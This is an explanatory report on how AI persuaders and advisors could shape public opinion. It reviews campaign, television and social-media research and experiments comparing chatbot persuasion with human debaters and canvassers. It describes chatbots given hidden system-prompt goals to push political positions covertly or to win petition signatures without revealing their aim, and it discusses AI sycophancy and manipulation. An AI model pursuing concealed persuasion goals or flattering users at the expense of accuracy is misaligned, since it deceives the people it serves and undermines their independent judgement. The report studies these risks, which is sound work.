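# How AI persuaders and AI advisors could change public debate and what societies believe

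## What are AI persuaders and AI advisors, and why might they change what societies believe?

An AI persuader is an AI system that someone has instructed or trained to move other people towards a chosen position. An AI advisor is an AI system that people consult for information, explanation or judgement, and whose answers shape their beliefs. A campaign chatbot that texts with voters and argues for the candidate is a persuader. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is an advisor when a voter asks it what a ballot measure would do.

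AI persuaders and AI advisors are already in use. According to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public, and hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, up from 200 million a year before. Chatbots are therefore now part of many people's information diet, the mix of sources and messages a person takes in over time.

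They also differ from a newspaper or a television channel, which sends the same words to its whole audience. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that a chatbot can adjust to a person's replies and exert influence gradually over long conversations. Humans review almost none of these exchanges, so a slant could go unnoticed for some time.

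### One chatbot in both roles

AI chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text to produce text. Developers then use further training, called post-training, to shape how a model behaves, for example how it follows instructions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used post-training to make models more persuasive.

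A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives a chatbot and users normally do not see. The operator may be the company that developed the model or another business that built a service on it. TDWI's *System Prompts 101* (2026) gives examples, such as telling a customer-service chatbot to stay on topic or never to discuss competitors. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, whereas post-training changes the model itself.

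Adding a few sentences to a chatbot's system prompt is enough to turn it from an advisor into a persuader. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot with web search, file upload and voice, and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. For one group, they added instructions to the system prompt, under the heading "Private confidential goals", to argue for or against universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The chatbot took the side opposite to the participant's own. Other participants used the same chatbot without these instructions, as an ordinary advisor.

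Stealth persuasion means slipping arguments into ordinary use of a chatbot without telling the user. In overt persuasion, the conversation is plainly about the issue and the AI argues for one side.

Outsiders can check for hidden instructions only in some cases. Lawfare notes that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes system prompts while other developers keep theirs private. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to never using system messages in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise objectivity. This commitment covers OpenAI's own products, but other businesses that build on its models may steer the point of view, within safety limits.

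An advisor can also change minds without anyone planning it. For example, a model may pick up a misconception from its training text and pass it on to anyone who asks. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as any case in which an AI system changes what its users believe, and they deliberately leave intent out of the definition. A persuader differs from an advisor in that somebody chose in advance what its users should come to believe.

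### Persuasion, manipulation and what they change

Persuasion can work by giving people reasons that they can inspect. Simon (2026) adds, in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, that people can also reject those reasons. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. Simon treats persuasion and manipulation as separate, while El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for both and call the benign kind "rational persuasion". They concede that the two kinds are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

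Hidden goals make it even harder to separate persuasion from manipulation. Suppose a chatbot gives only true and relevant reasons for a policy but conceals that its operator told it to promote that policy. El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulative output by its use of cognitive biases or misrepresented information, so this chatbot's output might not count as manipulative. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) require rational persuasion to have transparent goals, so the chatbot's output would not qualify as rational persuasion. They also distinguish the wrong done by the process from the harm done by the result. Manipulation may leave a person with a true belief, and an honest argument may lead someone to a harmful choice if it omits an important fact.

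Influence can affect beliefs or attitudes. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that traffic in the city centre has fallen. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as a charge on drivers. Evidence can directly disprove a belief but not an attitude. Beliefs and attitudes often change together, though a person may accept every fact about the traffic and still dislike the charge. Many experiments on political persuasion measure attitudes, so a large effect in them does not necessarily mean that anyone became better or worse informed.

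Polarisation also has two meanings. Issue polarisation is growing distance between groups' positions on policies or facts. *DeliberationBench* (2026), for example, measures the distance between the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans. Affective polarisation is growing dislike between political groups, whatever their positions. Most scholars measure it by how much people like their own party and dislike the other, according to *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025), though some count only the dislike. One kind can grow while the other shrinks, as the title of *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) indicates.

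### How researchers measure influence

Suppose a city is debating a charge for driving into the centre. Researchers ask 200 residents to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree with introducing the charge, and the average answer is 40. The researchers then pick 100 of them at random to talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge, while the other 100 talk with the same chatbot about gardening. When everyone answers the question again afterwards, the first group averages 50 and the gardening group averages 42.

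The gardening group is an active control group, which means its members do something similar but without the arguments. Their average still rose by two points, perhaps because they had thought about the question twice or had seen the news that day. The first group would probably have risen by the same amount without any persuasion, so the effect of the arguments is 50 − 42 = 8 percentage points. Here, a percentage-point effect means the average shift on the 0 to 100 scale, compared with a control group.

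How to interpret a measured persuasive effect depends on what the control group did. Velez and colleagues had their control participants chat about impressions of autumn, which isolates the effect of the persuasive conversation. Akbulut and colleagues had theirs read information cards that, like the chatbot, favoured one side. Their comparison therefore measures how much a conversation adds to the effect of reading one-sided material, so the total influence could be large even if the difference between the groups were small.

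The eight-point figure is an average over people. All 100 residents may have moved by eight points, or 16 may have moved by 50 while the rest did not move. The number who cross from opposition to support depends on how many started near the middle. Some studies also report the change in the share of people who would vote yes, again in percentage points, and readers can easily confuse the two figures.

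To compare studies that use different scales, researchers express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. If the residents' answers have an SD of 25 points, the eight-point shift is 8 ÷ 25 = 0.32 SD. In a city where opinions varied less, with an SD of 16 points, the same shift would be 0.5 SD. An effect can therefore be large in SDs because people's opinions differed little, as well as because the persuasion was strong.

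Outside an experiment, many people never encounter the argument. Suppose the researchers instead give 100 residents the chatbot for a month, with hidden instructions to mention the charge only when the conversation turns to transport. Transport comes up for 50 of them, and average support across all 100 ends up two points higher than in a control group whose chatbot never argued for the charge. This two-point difference is the effect of being assigned to the treatment, which statisticians call the intent-to-treat effect. An operator planning such a scheme would care about this figure because it includes the people the scheme failed to reach.

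To estimate the effect of actually receiving the arguments, Velez and colleagues use the standard method of dividing the effect of assignment by the extra share of people whom assignment exposed. Here that gives 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points. Comparing only the 50 exposed residents with the control group would mislead, because people who chat about transport may differ from those who do not. The calculation assumes that the hidden instructions had no effect on residents who never heard an argument, and that they did not discourage anyone from hearing one.

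Whether an effect on individuals shifts public opinion also depends on the direction of the arguments. Experimenters often have the chatbot argue against whatever each participant already thinks, and count every move towards the chatbot's side as positive. If the charge's supporters drop by eight points and an equal number of opponents rise by eight, the study records an effect of eight points. The two camps are then 16 points closer together, but the city's average opinion has not changed.

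### Two rival expectations

On the hopeful view, AI restores a shared and more accurate picture of the world. People disagree about facts partly because they have heard different things, and few have time to check. An AI advisor can give supporters of every party the same well-informed explanation at almost no cost, and can address the particular doubt that keeps someone believing a false claim. If its answers are sound, people with different mistaken beliefs end up closer to the same truth. Askell and Carlsmith express a version of this hope in *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. They want honest AI to help people debate productively and resolve disagreements. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) offers some support for this mechanism. AI advice brought people's choices closer together in tasks where the AI supplied a larger share of opposing arguments,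 and conversations with more objective facts were also associated with more agreement.

In the pessimistic view, AI makes societies more divided, more deluded or more prone to shared mistakes. Division could come from persuaders that serve rival camps, or from personalised misinformation that shows people only what matches their existing beliefs, as described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements. Delusion could come from sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also found less agreement between people in conversations where the AI flattered them more. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an extreme form, "atomisation", in which communities of belief break up into isolated pairs of a person and an AI, each with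 its own standards of knowledge. Correlated error, in which many people make the same mistake at once, could come from relying on the same source. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of this risk if most people depend on AI agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives.

These fears conflict when they concern the same question, because a society cannot easily split into millions of private realities and also settle on one false story. It could, however, split over conspiracy theories and settle on a false story about nutrition. The hopeful and worried views also rely on some of the same facts. For example, if one advisor serves everybody, its good and bad answers spread equally well.

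### Accuracy, agreement and control

The dispute mixes three questions: whether beliefs become truer, whether they become more alike, and who controls them. The invented city can show how the first two can have different answers. Suppose the charge would cut traffic by 20%, but one resident expects 30% and another expects 40%. Their average error is 15 percentage points, and their estimates differ by 10. Both then consult AI advisors.

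| Their estimates afterwards | Average error (was 15) | Gap between them (was 10) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% | 0 | 0 | Truer and more alike |
| 20% and 40% | 10 | 20 | Truer but less alike |
| 50% and 50% | 30 | 0 | Less true but more alike |
| 10% and 60% | 25 | 50 | Less true and less alike |

Beliefs converge when different people move towards the same picture of the world, whether or not that picture is true. The first and third rows both show convergence, so finding convergence does not show that anyone is better informed. A narrower gap between parties is even weaker evidence of that. If many people took up private delusions unrelated to party, the parties' average beliefs could become more similar even as individuals' beliefs became more different.

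Accuracy is harder to judge for attitudes, because no measurement can show whether the city should charge drivers. *DeliberationBench* instead compares the changes in people's views after conversations with LLMs to the changes in deliberative opinion polls, in which citizens study balanced material and discuss it before giving their opinions. Using these polls as a standard assumes that such discussion is a good guide to what people ought to think, which is open to argument.

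The table does not show who controls the AI. Two residents may both reach the correct 20% because one company's model told them, and the company could later change that answer. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes how people who rely on similar AI systems can come to agree without deliberating with each other, while a small number of systems come to mediate what large populations believe. Burtell and Woodside expect persuasive power to shift towards those with the money, data and expertise to use AI well. Both points hold even if the answers are true, so testing a chatbot's accuracy cannot settle who should be able to write its instructions.

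## How much does changing what people hear change what they think?

For decades before chatbots existed, researchers measured how election campaigns, television and social media change opinions. Their results are the obvious comparison for AI, but they seem to conflict. Campaign contact just before a US general election hardly changes how people vote. Fox News viewers who watched CNN for a month changed several of their beliefs. Reordering people's Facebook feeds did not change their political attitudes, but a change of feed did shift some X users' attitudes. Knowing the ways a message can change an opinion helps make sense of these differences.

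### How messages change opinions

In the invented city that is debating a charge for driving into the centre, a resident may warm to the charge after learning that a similar one cut traffic elsewhere. A fact can only persuade someone this way if it is new to them. The political scientists Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, argue that by election day most voters have already met the relevant information in the news and taken in as much as they care to, so a campaign has little left to teach them.

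A message can also change which issues seem important. After a week of stories about air pollution, a resident may judge the charge by its effect on children's lungs rather than on shops, without changing any belief about either effect. Kalla and Broockman expect such shifts to be brief because they weaken once people hear competing arguments.

Many residents will not study the charge and will instead rely on cues about who supports it, such as a trusted mayor's endorsement. A party label on a ballot is a similar cue. When these cues are strong, other messages have less influence. American voters' opinions on issues increasingly match their party's, so new information about a candidate rarely gives them a reason to vote against it.

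People are also influenced by what they believe the majority thinks. If most neighbours seem to favour the charge, a resident may take that as evidence that it is sensible, or may not want to stand out. Because people respond to the majority they perceive, a misleading picture of public opinion can have the same effect as a true one.

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even when they have no new evidence for it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. It is much harder to test whether the effects of repeated political arguments accumulate. Even on favourable assumptions, an experiment would need more than 12,000 participants to distinguish the effect of two partisan news articles from the effect of one.

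Finally, people choose their sources, partly for political reasons. If opponents of the charge read only newspapers that oppose it, they never see the arguments in its favour. But Broockman and Kalla (2025) argue in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* that people also get into the habit of watching partisan channels for reasons other than politics, even when they do not fully share a channel's slant. More than half of these channels' viewers are weak partisans, independents or supporters of the other party, so many may be open to persuasion.

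### Epistemic vigilance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than they appear in stories about propaganda. They compare a claim with what they already believe and consider whether its source is competent and means them well, an ability that he and his colleagues call epistemic vigilance. People may accept an implausible claim if they hear a good argument for it, but usually not on a stranger's word alone. Mercier concludes that mass persuasion mostly fails unless it tells people something they were already inclined to accept.

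This would explain why a doorstep canvasser, a stranger with an obvious motive, has so little effect. But people can't screen a story that their news channel never ran. They also judge plausibility by what they already believe, so someone whose sources have misled them for years may find the next misleading claim reasonable. And trust can carry over from one subject to another, so a chatbot that has given good answers about recipes and tax forms might get a more favourable hearing on politics than a canvasser would.

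### Election campaigns

Kalla and Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments on campaign contact and advertising with nine new studies of door-to-door canvassing. In most of these studies, researchers randomly chose which voters a real campaign would try to persuade, then compared their votes or voting intentions with those of other voters. The averages below come from the existing experiments and are in percentage points of vote share, not points on the 0 to 100 agreement scale.

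| Type of election and timing | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |
| Party primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |

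An effect of 0.13 points means about one extra vote for every 800 people contacted. The average effect in Kalla and Broockman's own experiments near the 2016 election was also almost exactly zero, even though canvassers had spoken face to face with every voter in the comparison. Poor canvassing alone does not explain this result, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where party labels could not guide voters.

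Persuasion early in a campaign tended to fade. Canvassing in Ohio in late August and early September 2016 raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations, or about six points, but the gain had disappeared by election day. The same canvassing programme had no effect on that race in the final weeks before the election. In an earlier experiment, the effect of television advertisements for Rick Perry, a candidate for governor of Texas, disappeared within a week.

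Kalla and Broockman argue that the effect is not zero simply because rival campaigns cancel each other out, since the other side could not have aimed its replies only at the voters the researchers had picked at random. Their experiments do not show what would happen if one side stopped campaigning altogether, or if a candidate took different positions. They also do not rule out that many contacts have a cumulative effect that a single contact does not reveal.

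Zero is not the right comparison for every AI result. If an experiment asks about a policy and measures opinion right after a conversation with a chatbot, the closest comparisons in the table are ballot measures and early contact measured immediately, where ordinary campaigning also seems to work. A claim that AI can swing a presidential election should be judged against the harder comparison in the first row.

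### Partisan television

People may spend hours every week watching a news channel, compared with a minute reading a campaign leaflet. Fox News, a conservative channel, launched in 1996 and reached American towns gradually as local cable companies added it. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) used this gradual rollout to compare 9,256 towns. It found that between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where Fox News had become available than in towns where it hadn't.

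That figure is an average over whole towns, including people who never watched, so the effect on viewers must have been larger. It relies on the assumption that, among otherwise similar towns, those that got Fox News early were not already moving towards the Republicans. Some scholars also doubted that a channel with so few viewers could shift many votes. Election results also cannot show which beliefs or priorities changed, as Broockman and Kalla point out in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

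*Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with 763 regular Fox News viewers who were willing to watch CNN, a rival channel that was far more critical of President Trump. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN in September 2020. To be paid, these viewers had to pass quizzes about the programmes, and on average they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly. They watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week, according to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022).

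CNN had concentrated on the pandemic and Fox News on racial protests. After the month, the paid group rated COVID-19 as more important than the control group did. They were also less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots, and more likely to support voting by mail. Their rating of Trump fell by three points. But their views on policing, climate change and race barely changed, and the experiment found no effect on how they voted.

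These viewers distrusted CNN at the start and trusted it no more at the end, yet they still learned from it. People can evidently learn from a source they distrust, at least when they hear it for hours every week. The viewers did become more sceptical of Fox News. Their disagreement with the statement that the channel would discuss something bad Trump had done rose by 0.20 SD. Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the change to "partisan coverage filtering", in which a channel leaves out news that hurts its own side. Someone who hears only that channel has no way of noticing what it left out.

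Two months later, most participants had gone back to watching Fox News, and Lempinen reports that their opinions had gone back too. The experiment probably changed opinions more than a recommendation to watch CNN would, because the participants were volunteers and were paid through quizzes to concentrate. But a month of CNN is short compared with years of watching Fox News.

### Social media

Some social media experiments take people off the platform altogether. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They paid 27% to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote and the rest to deactivate them for only one week.

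People who left Facebook became worse at recognising recent news events (by 0.098 SD). They may have become slightly better at telling true claims from misinformation (by 0.042 SD), but this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Leaving either platform had almost no effect on issue polarisation or affective polarisation. A deactivation experiment during the 2022 French election, described in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, also found that Facebook helped people keep up with the news.

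An earlier experiment, run before the 2018 US midterms, found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarisation by 0.10 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues suggest that removing one source of politics matters less during a presidential campaign, because people hear about politics from so many others. Kalla and Broockman give a similar explanation for the weak effects of late campaigning.

Other experiments kept people on the platform and changed what they saw. During the 2020 campaign, academics working with Meta replaced algorithmic ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that users saw substantially different political content and engaged less with the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook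 are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users, and none of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs changed. One reason may be that only a small fraction of what people saw from these sources was political information or news.

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off was the wrong test. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could randomly assign people to either one without the company's help. The 4,965 active US users in their main sample spent about seven weeks on their assigned feed.

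Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarisation.

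The difference may come from the accounts that people follow. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists, and some users began following the conservative activists it showed them, which kept those accounts in their feeds. Even in chronological order, the feeds of people who had tried the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. If Facebook's algorithm had likewise shaped its users' networks before 2020, turning it off for a few months would not have undone its influence.

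This explanation is plausible for Facebook but has not been tested there. Even on X, the people who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from other users in ways that made them easier to influence. They were also a minority, so the result for switching the algorithm on comes from about 1,200 participants.

Changing how many hostile political posts people see can change affective polarisation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move such posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, growing colder when people saw more hostility and warmer when they saw less. The change was narrower than switching off a whole algorithm, but it targeted the posts most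 likely to affect how people feel about opponents.

### Why the results differ

How much people change their minds depends a good deal on how much new information they get. A leaflet in the last week of a campaign adds almost nothing to what voters have already heard, while a month of CNN gave Fox News viewers many hours of stories that their usual channel had left out. Reordering a Facebook feed falls somewhere in between, because people still had the same friends, followed the same accounts and got the same news outside the platform.

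Beliefs about recent events and judgements of what is important moved fairly easily, but party loyalty and votes hardly moved in the experiments that lasted a few weeks. Fox News does seem to have shifted votes as it spread across the country, but over a period of up to four years. So with AI, a lasting change in where people get their information deserves more attention than a single persuasive message, even if the message has the larger immediate effect.

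### What the experiments cannot detect

An experiment can miss an effect that is small but still matters. Allcott and colleagues estimated that five extra weeks off Facebook reduced affective polarisation by 0.031 SD, which was too small to distinguish from zero after they adjusted for multiple tests. But affective polarisation in the United States has grown by an average of only 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so if the estimate is correct, those five weeks offset about a year and a half of growth.

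Averages can also hide large effects on a few people. Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, tracked how long Americans spent on four platforms and found no significant link between that time and their ability to tell true claims from false ones. But a small number of people see most of the false information online, and Li and colleagues note that the result could be different for them. Total time on a platform is also a poor measure of what somebody saw there.

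Effects that reach a whole society at once are the hardest to detect. In all of these experiments on individuals, the treatment and control groups lived in the same country, with the same politicians and newspapers, so comparing the groups cancels out any influence they share, however large. If Facebook disappeared for everybody, news organisations might cover different stories, and people would find other places to argue. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking algorithms may also change what people choose to post. Posts written to rank well reach users in both groups.

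## How persuasive is AI in conversation, and is it better than people?

Early LLMs were about as persuasive as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of 0.02 SD, too small to distinguish from zero, although results varied widely between studies. Those studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In most experiments with newer models, the AI has been more persuasive than people.

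### Candidates and a ballot measure

In December 2025 Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which chatbots argued for candidates in real elections. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a 0 to 100 scale and wrote down their reasons, which the researchers gave to a chatbot. Each participant then chatted for about six minutes with the chatbot, which argued for a randomly chosen candidate. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

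Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average effect at two to three points. People who already supported the chatbot's candidate became only slightly firmer in their support, while opponents moved more. Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump, but Smithsonian magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* puts the shift towards Trump at more than two points. The effects were larger before the 2025 national elections in Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), where voters moved about ten points towards a candidate they had opposed.

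Opinions moved further still in Massachusetts, where about 500 people talked with a chatbot about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs and their views shifted by roughly 10 to 14 points. The gap between this result and the US presidential one fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that ordinary campaigns also have more success with ballot measures than with general elections. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the people who knew least about politics were the easiest to persuade, which also fits that finding. The results from Canada and Poland fit less well, because voters there also had party labels to guide them.

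Waldron describes the shift among Trump voters as about four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The chatbots' advantage over advertising was smaller on policy issues, since professionally made videos typically move opinion by about 4.5 points. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained a month later, which would be a point or less for the US candidates. Lin and colleagues ran their US experiment early and measured opinions immediately, so their results should be compared with the effect of early campaign contact, not with the near-zero effect of contact just before an election.

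### Chatbots against campaign videos

Lin and colleagues took their advertising figures from earlier studies with other participants. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Chen, Kalla and Le instead tested chatbots and a human advocate in the same experiment. In August 2025 they asked Americans whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing in favour, some chatted with one of four LLMs, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

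The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 percentage points. All four models were more persuasive than the video. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect and Grok 4 the smallest. In a second experiment that November, with newer models from three of the four companies, Claude was again the most persuasive and Grok the least.

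The researchers planned the same comparison for an argument against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page. They instead used a result from one of their earlier studies, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. This gave an effect of 5.9 points for the human video and 13.6 for the chatbots, but the immigration result is more reliable.

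Even there, the human advocate had a minute at most, while the chatbots wrote a median of 614 words and could answer objections. The video achieved two thirds of the chatbots' effect in far less time. The comparison is still useful for a campaign deciding how to spend its money, because campaigns buy short videos. But it provides little evidence about whether a person in the same conversation would have done worse than the AI.

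### AI against laypeople, champion debaters and canvassers

The most thorough test of that question is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Kobi Hackenburg and other researchers, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, ran its four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first and third, British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100. Software then randomly paired each of them with an AI or human persuader, and the two exchanged text messages for a median of 14 minutes. Participants could leave after their second exchange, and nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. Afterwards they rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

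The researchers instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information, and went to some trouble to find human opponents who might beat them.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top 10% | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; prizes up to £1,000; about 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
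| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; same prizes; 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; same prizes; a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 laypeople who had competed over four rounds to change strangers' minds. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy positions, picking those they expected to argue best. Debaters and tournament winners earned a bonus for each conversation in proportion to how close their effect came to the AI's. They would have earned £15 for matching the AI, and the debaters averaged about £8.50.

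The AI moved people by about 13 points, calculated by adding each group's effect to the AI's lead over that group. Skill matters among humans, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of random laypeople, but their effect was still only about two thirds of the AI's. Coaching the debaters afterwards narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

To check whether the average hid a few exceptional people, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who had argued in the first two experiments. They found no good evidence that any of them was better than the AI. Most had held only about 8 to 20 conversations, too few to measure one person's ability precisely, but if several had been far better than the AI, the estimates should have shown some sign of it. The AI was also more persuasive than people on average for each of the ten policy positions, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

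Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of humans. Some people would have changed sides after any conversation, so the 16.5 percentage point difference between AI and humans is more informative than the 48%. The AI's lead was also larger among people who were less favourable at the start, at 8.7 points compared with 3.7 among the more favourable. The researchers note that people who already agreed had less room to move.

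The canvassers had more practical experience than anyone else in the study, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, but they did slightly worse than the debaters. A canvasser's skill may partly be in stopping people on the street or reading their faces, and neither was possible here.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated the same positions, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, leaving the AI with a lead of 1.5 points. The researchers argue that participants who had only told them what they seemed to want to hear would be unlikely to show any effect so long afterwards. The remaining effect makes it more likely that the original shift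 was at least partly real, although most of it did not last.

### From opinions to actions

A campaign usually wants people to do something, such as vote, donate or sign. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, they assigned each participant one of several petitions, on subjects such as electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. A chatbot, instructed not to reveal its aim, then tried to get the person to sign. A signature counted only if the person submitted their name and email address on a separate website.

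The persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat. Participants in the first experiment could also donate part of a bonus of £0.50 to £4 to the organisation behind the petition, and the chatbot increased the average donation by eight pence.

The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not also collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither was distinguishable from zero. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

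Part of the explanation seems to be that the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, but added signatures mainly among those who already did. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because all eight strategies had similar effects on signing (16.2 to 23.7 points), and a correlation is hard to detect when one of the quantities barely varies. Still, we cannot assume that a lead in changing opinions carries over to actions.

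The petition study had no human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other experiments on petitions, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found that the chatbots' effects were comparable to the earlier ones and often larger. Those experiments differed so much in their methods that the comparison is only a rough guide.

The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* directly compared how well AI and human canvassers persuade people to donate to charity. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than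 three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to give (by six percentage points), and those who gave also gave more.

These donations were very small, and came from money the researchers had just given participants. AppcoUK's actual donors to the charity gave an average of about £36 each. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that the researchers overstate this result, because gifts of a fraction of a pound may not reflect how people make real donation decisions. The researchers themselves call the outcome "low-stakes" and say that results could differ for large or recurring donations. When they offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers on donations.

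### Does winning a text chat make AI more persuasive than people?

Together these experiments give good evidence that AI is better than skilled people at changing the opinions of strangers who have agreed to a text conversation. Linch accepts that AI does well in such settings but takes a broader view of persuasion that includes building relationships, capturing attention and making ideas popular. By that standard, Linch places current AI between the median person and the median professional. The disagreement is largely about which human advantages the experiments left out and how much those advantages matter.

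Speech is one of them. The debaters took about 95 seconds to type a 54-word reply, which a person could say aloud in around 20 seconds. The study's rules also slowed them down by banning pasting in prepared text and typing while they waited for a reply. The AI sent 294 words almost at once. Its lead over even coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to human speed and length, so the text format probably helped it a good deal. A chatbot that speaks has to keep to a pace listeners can follow.

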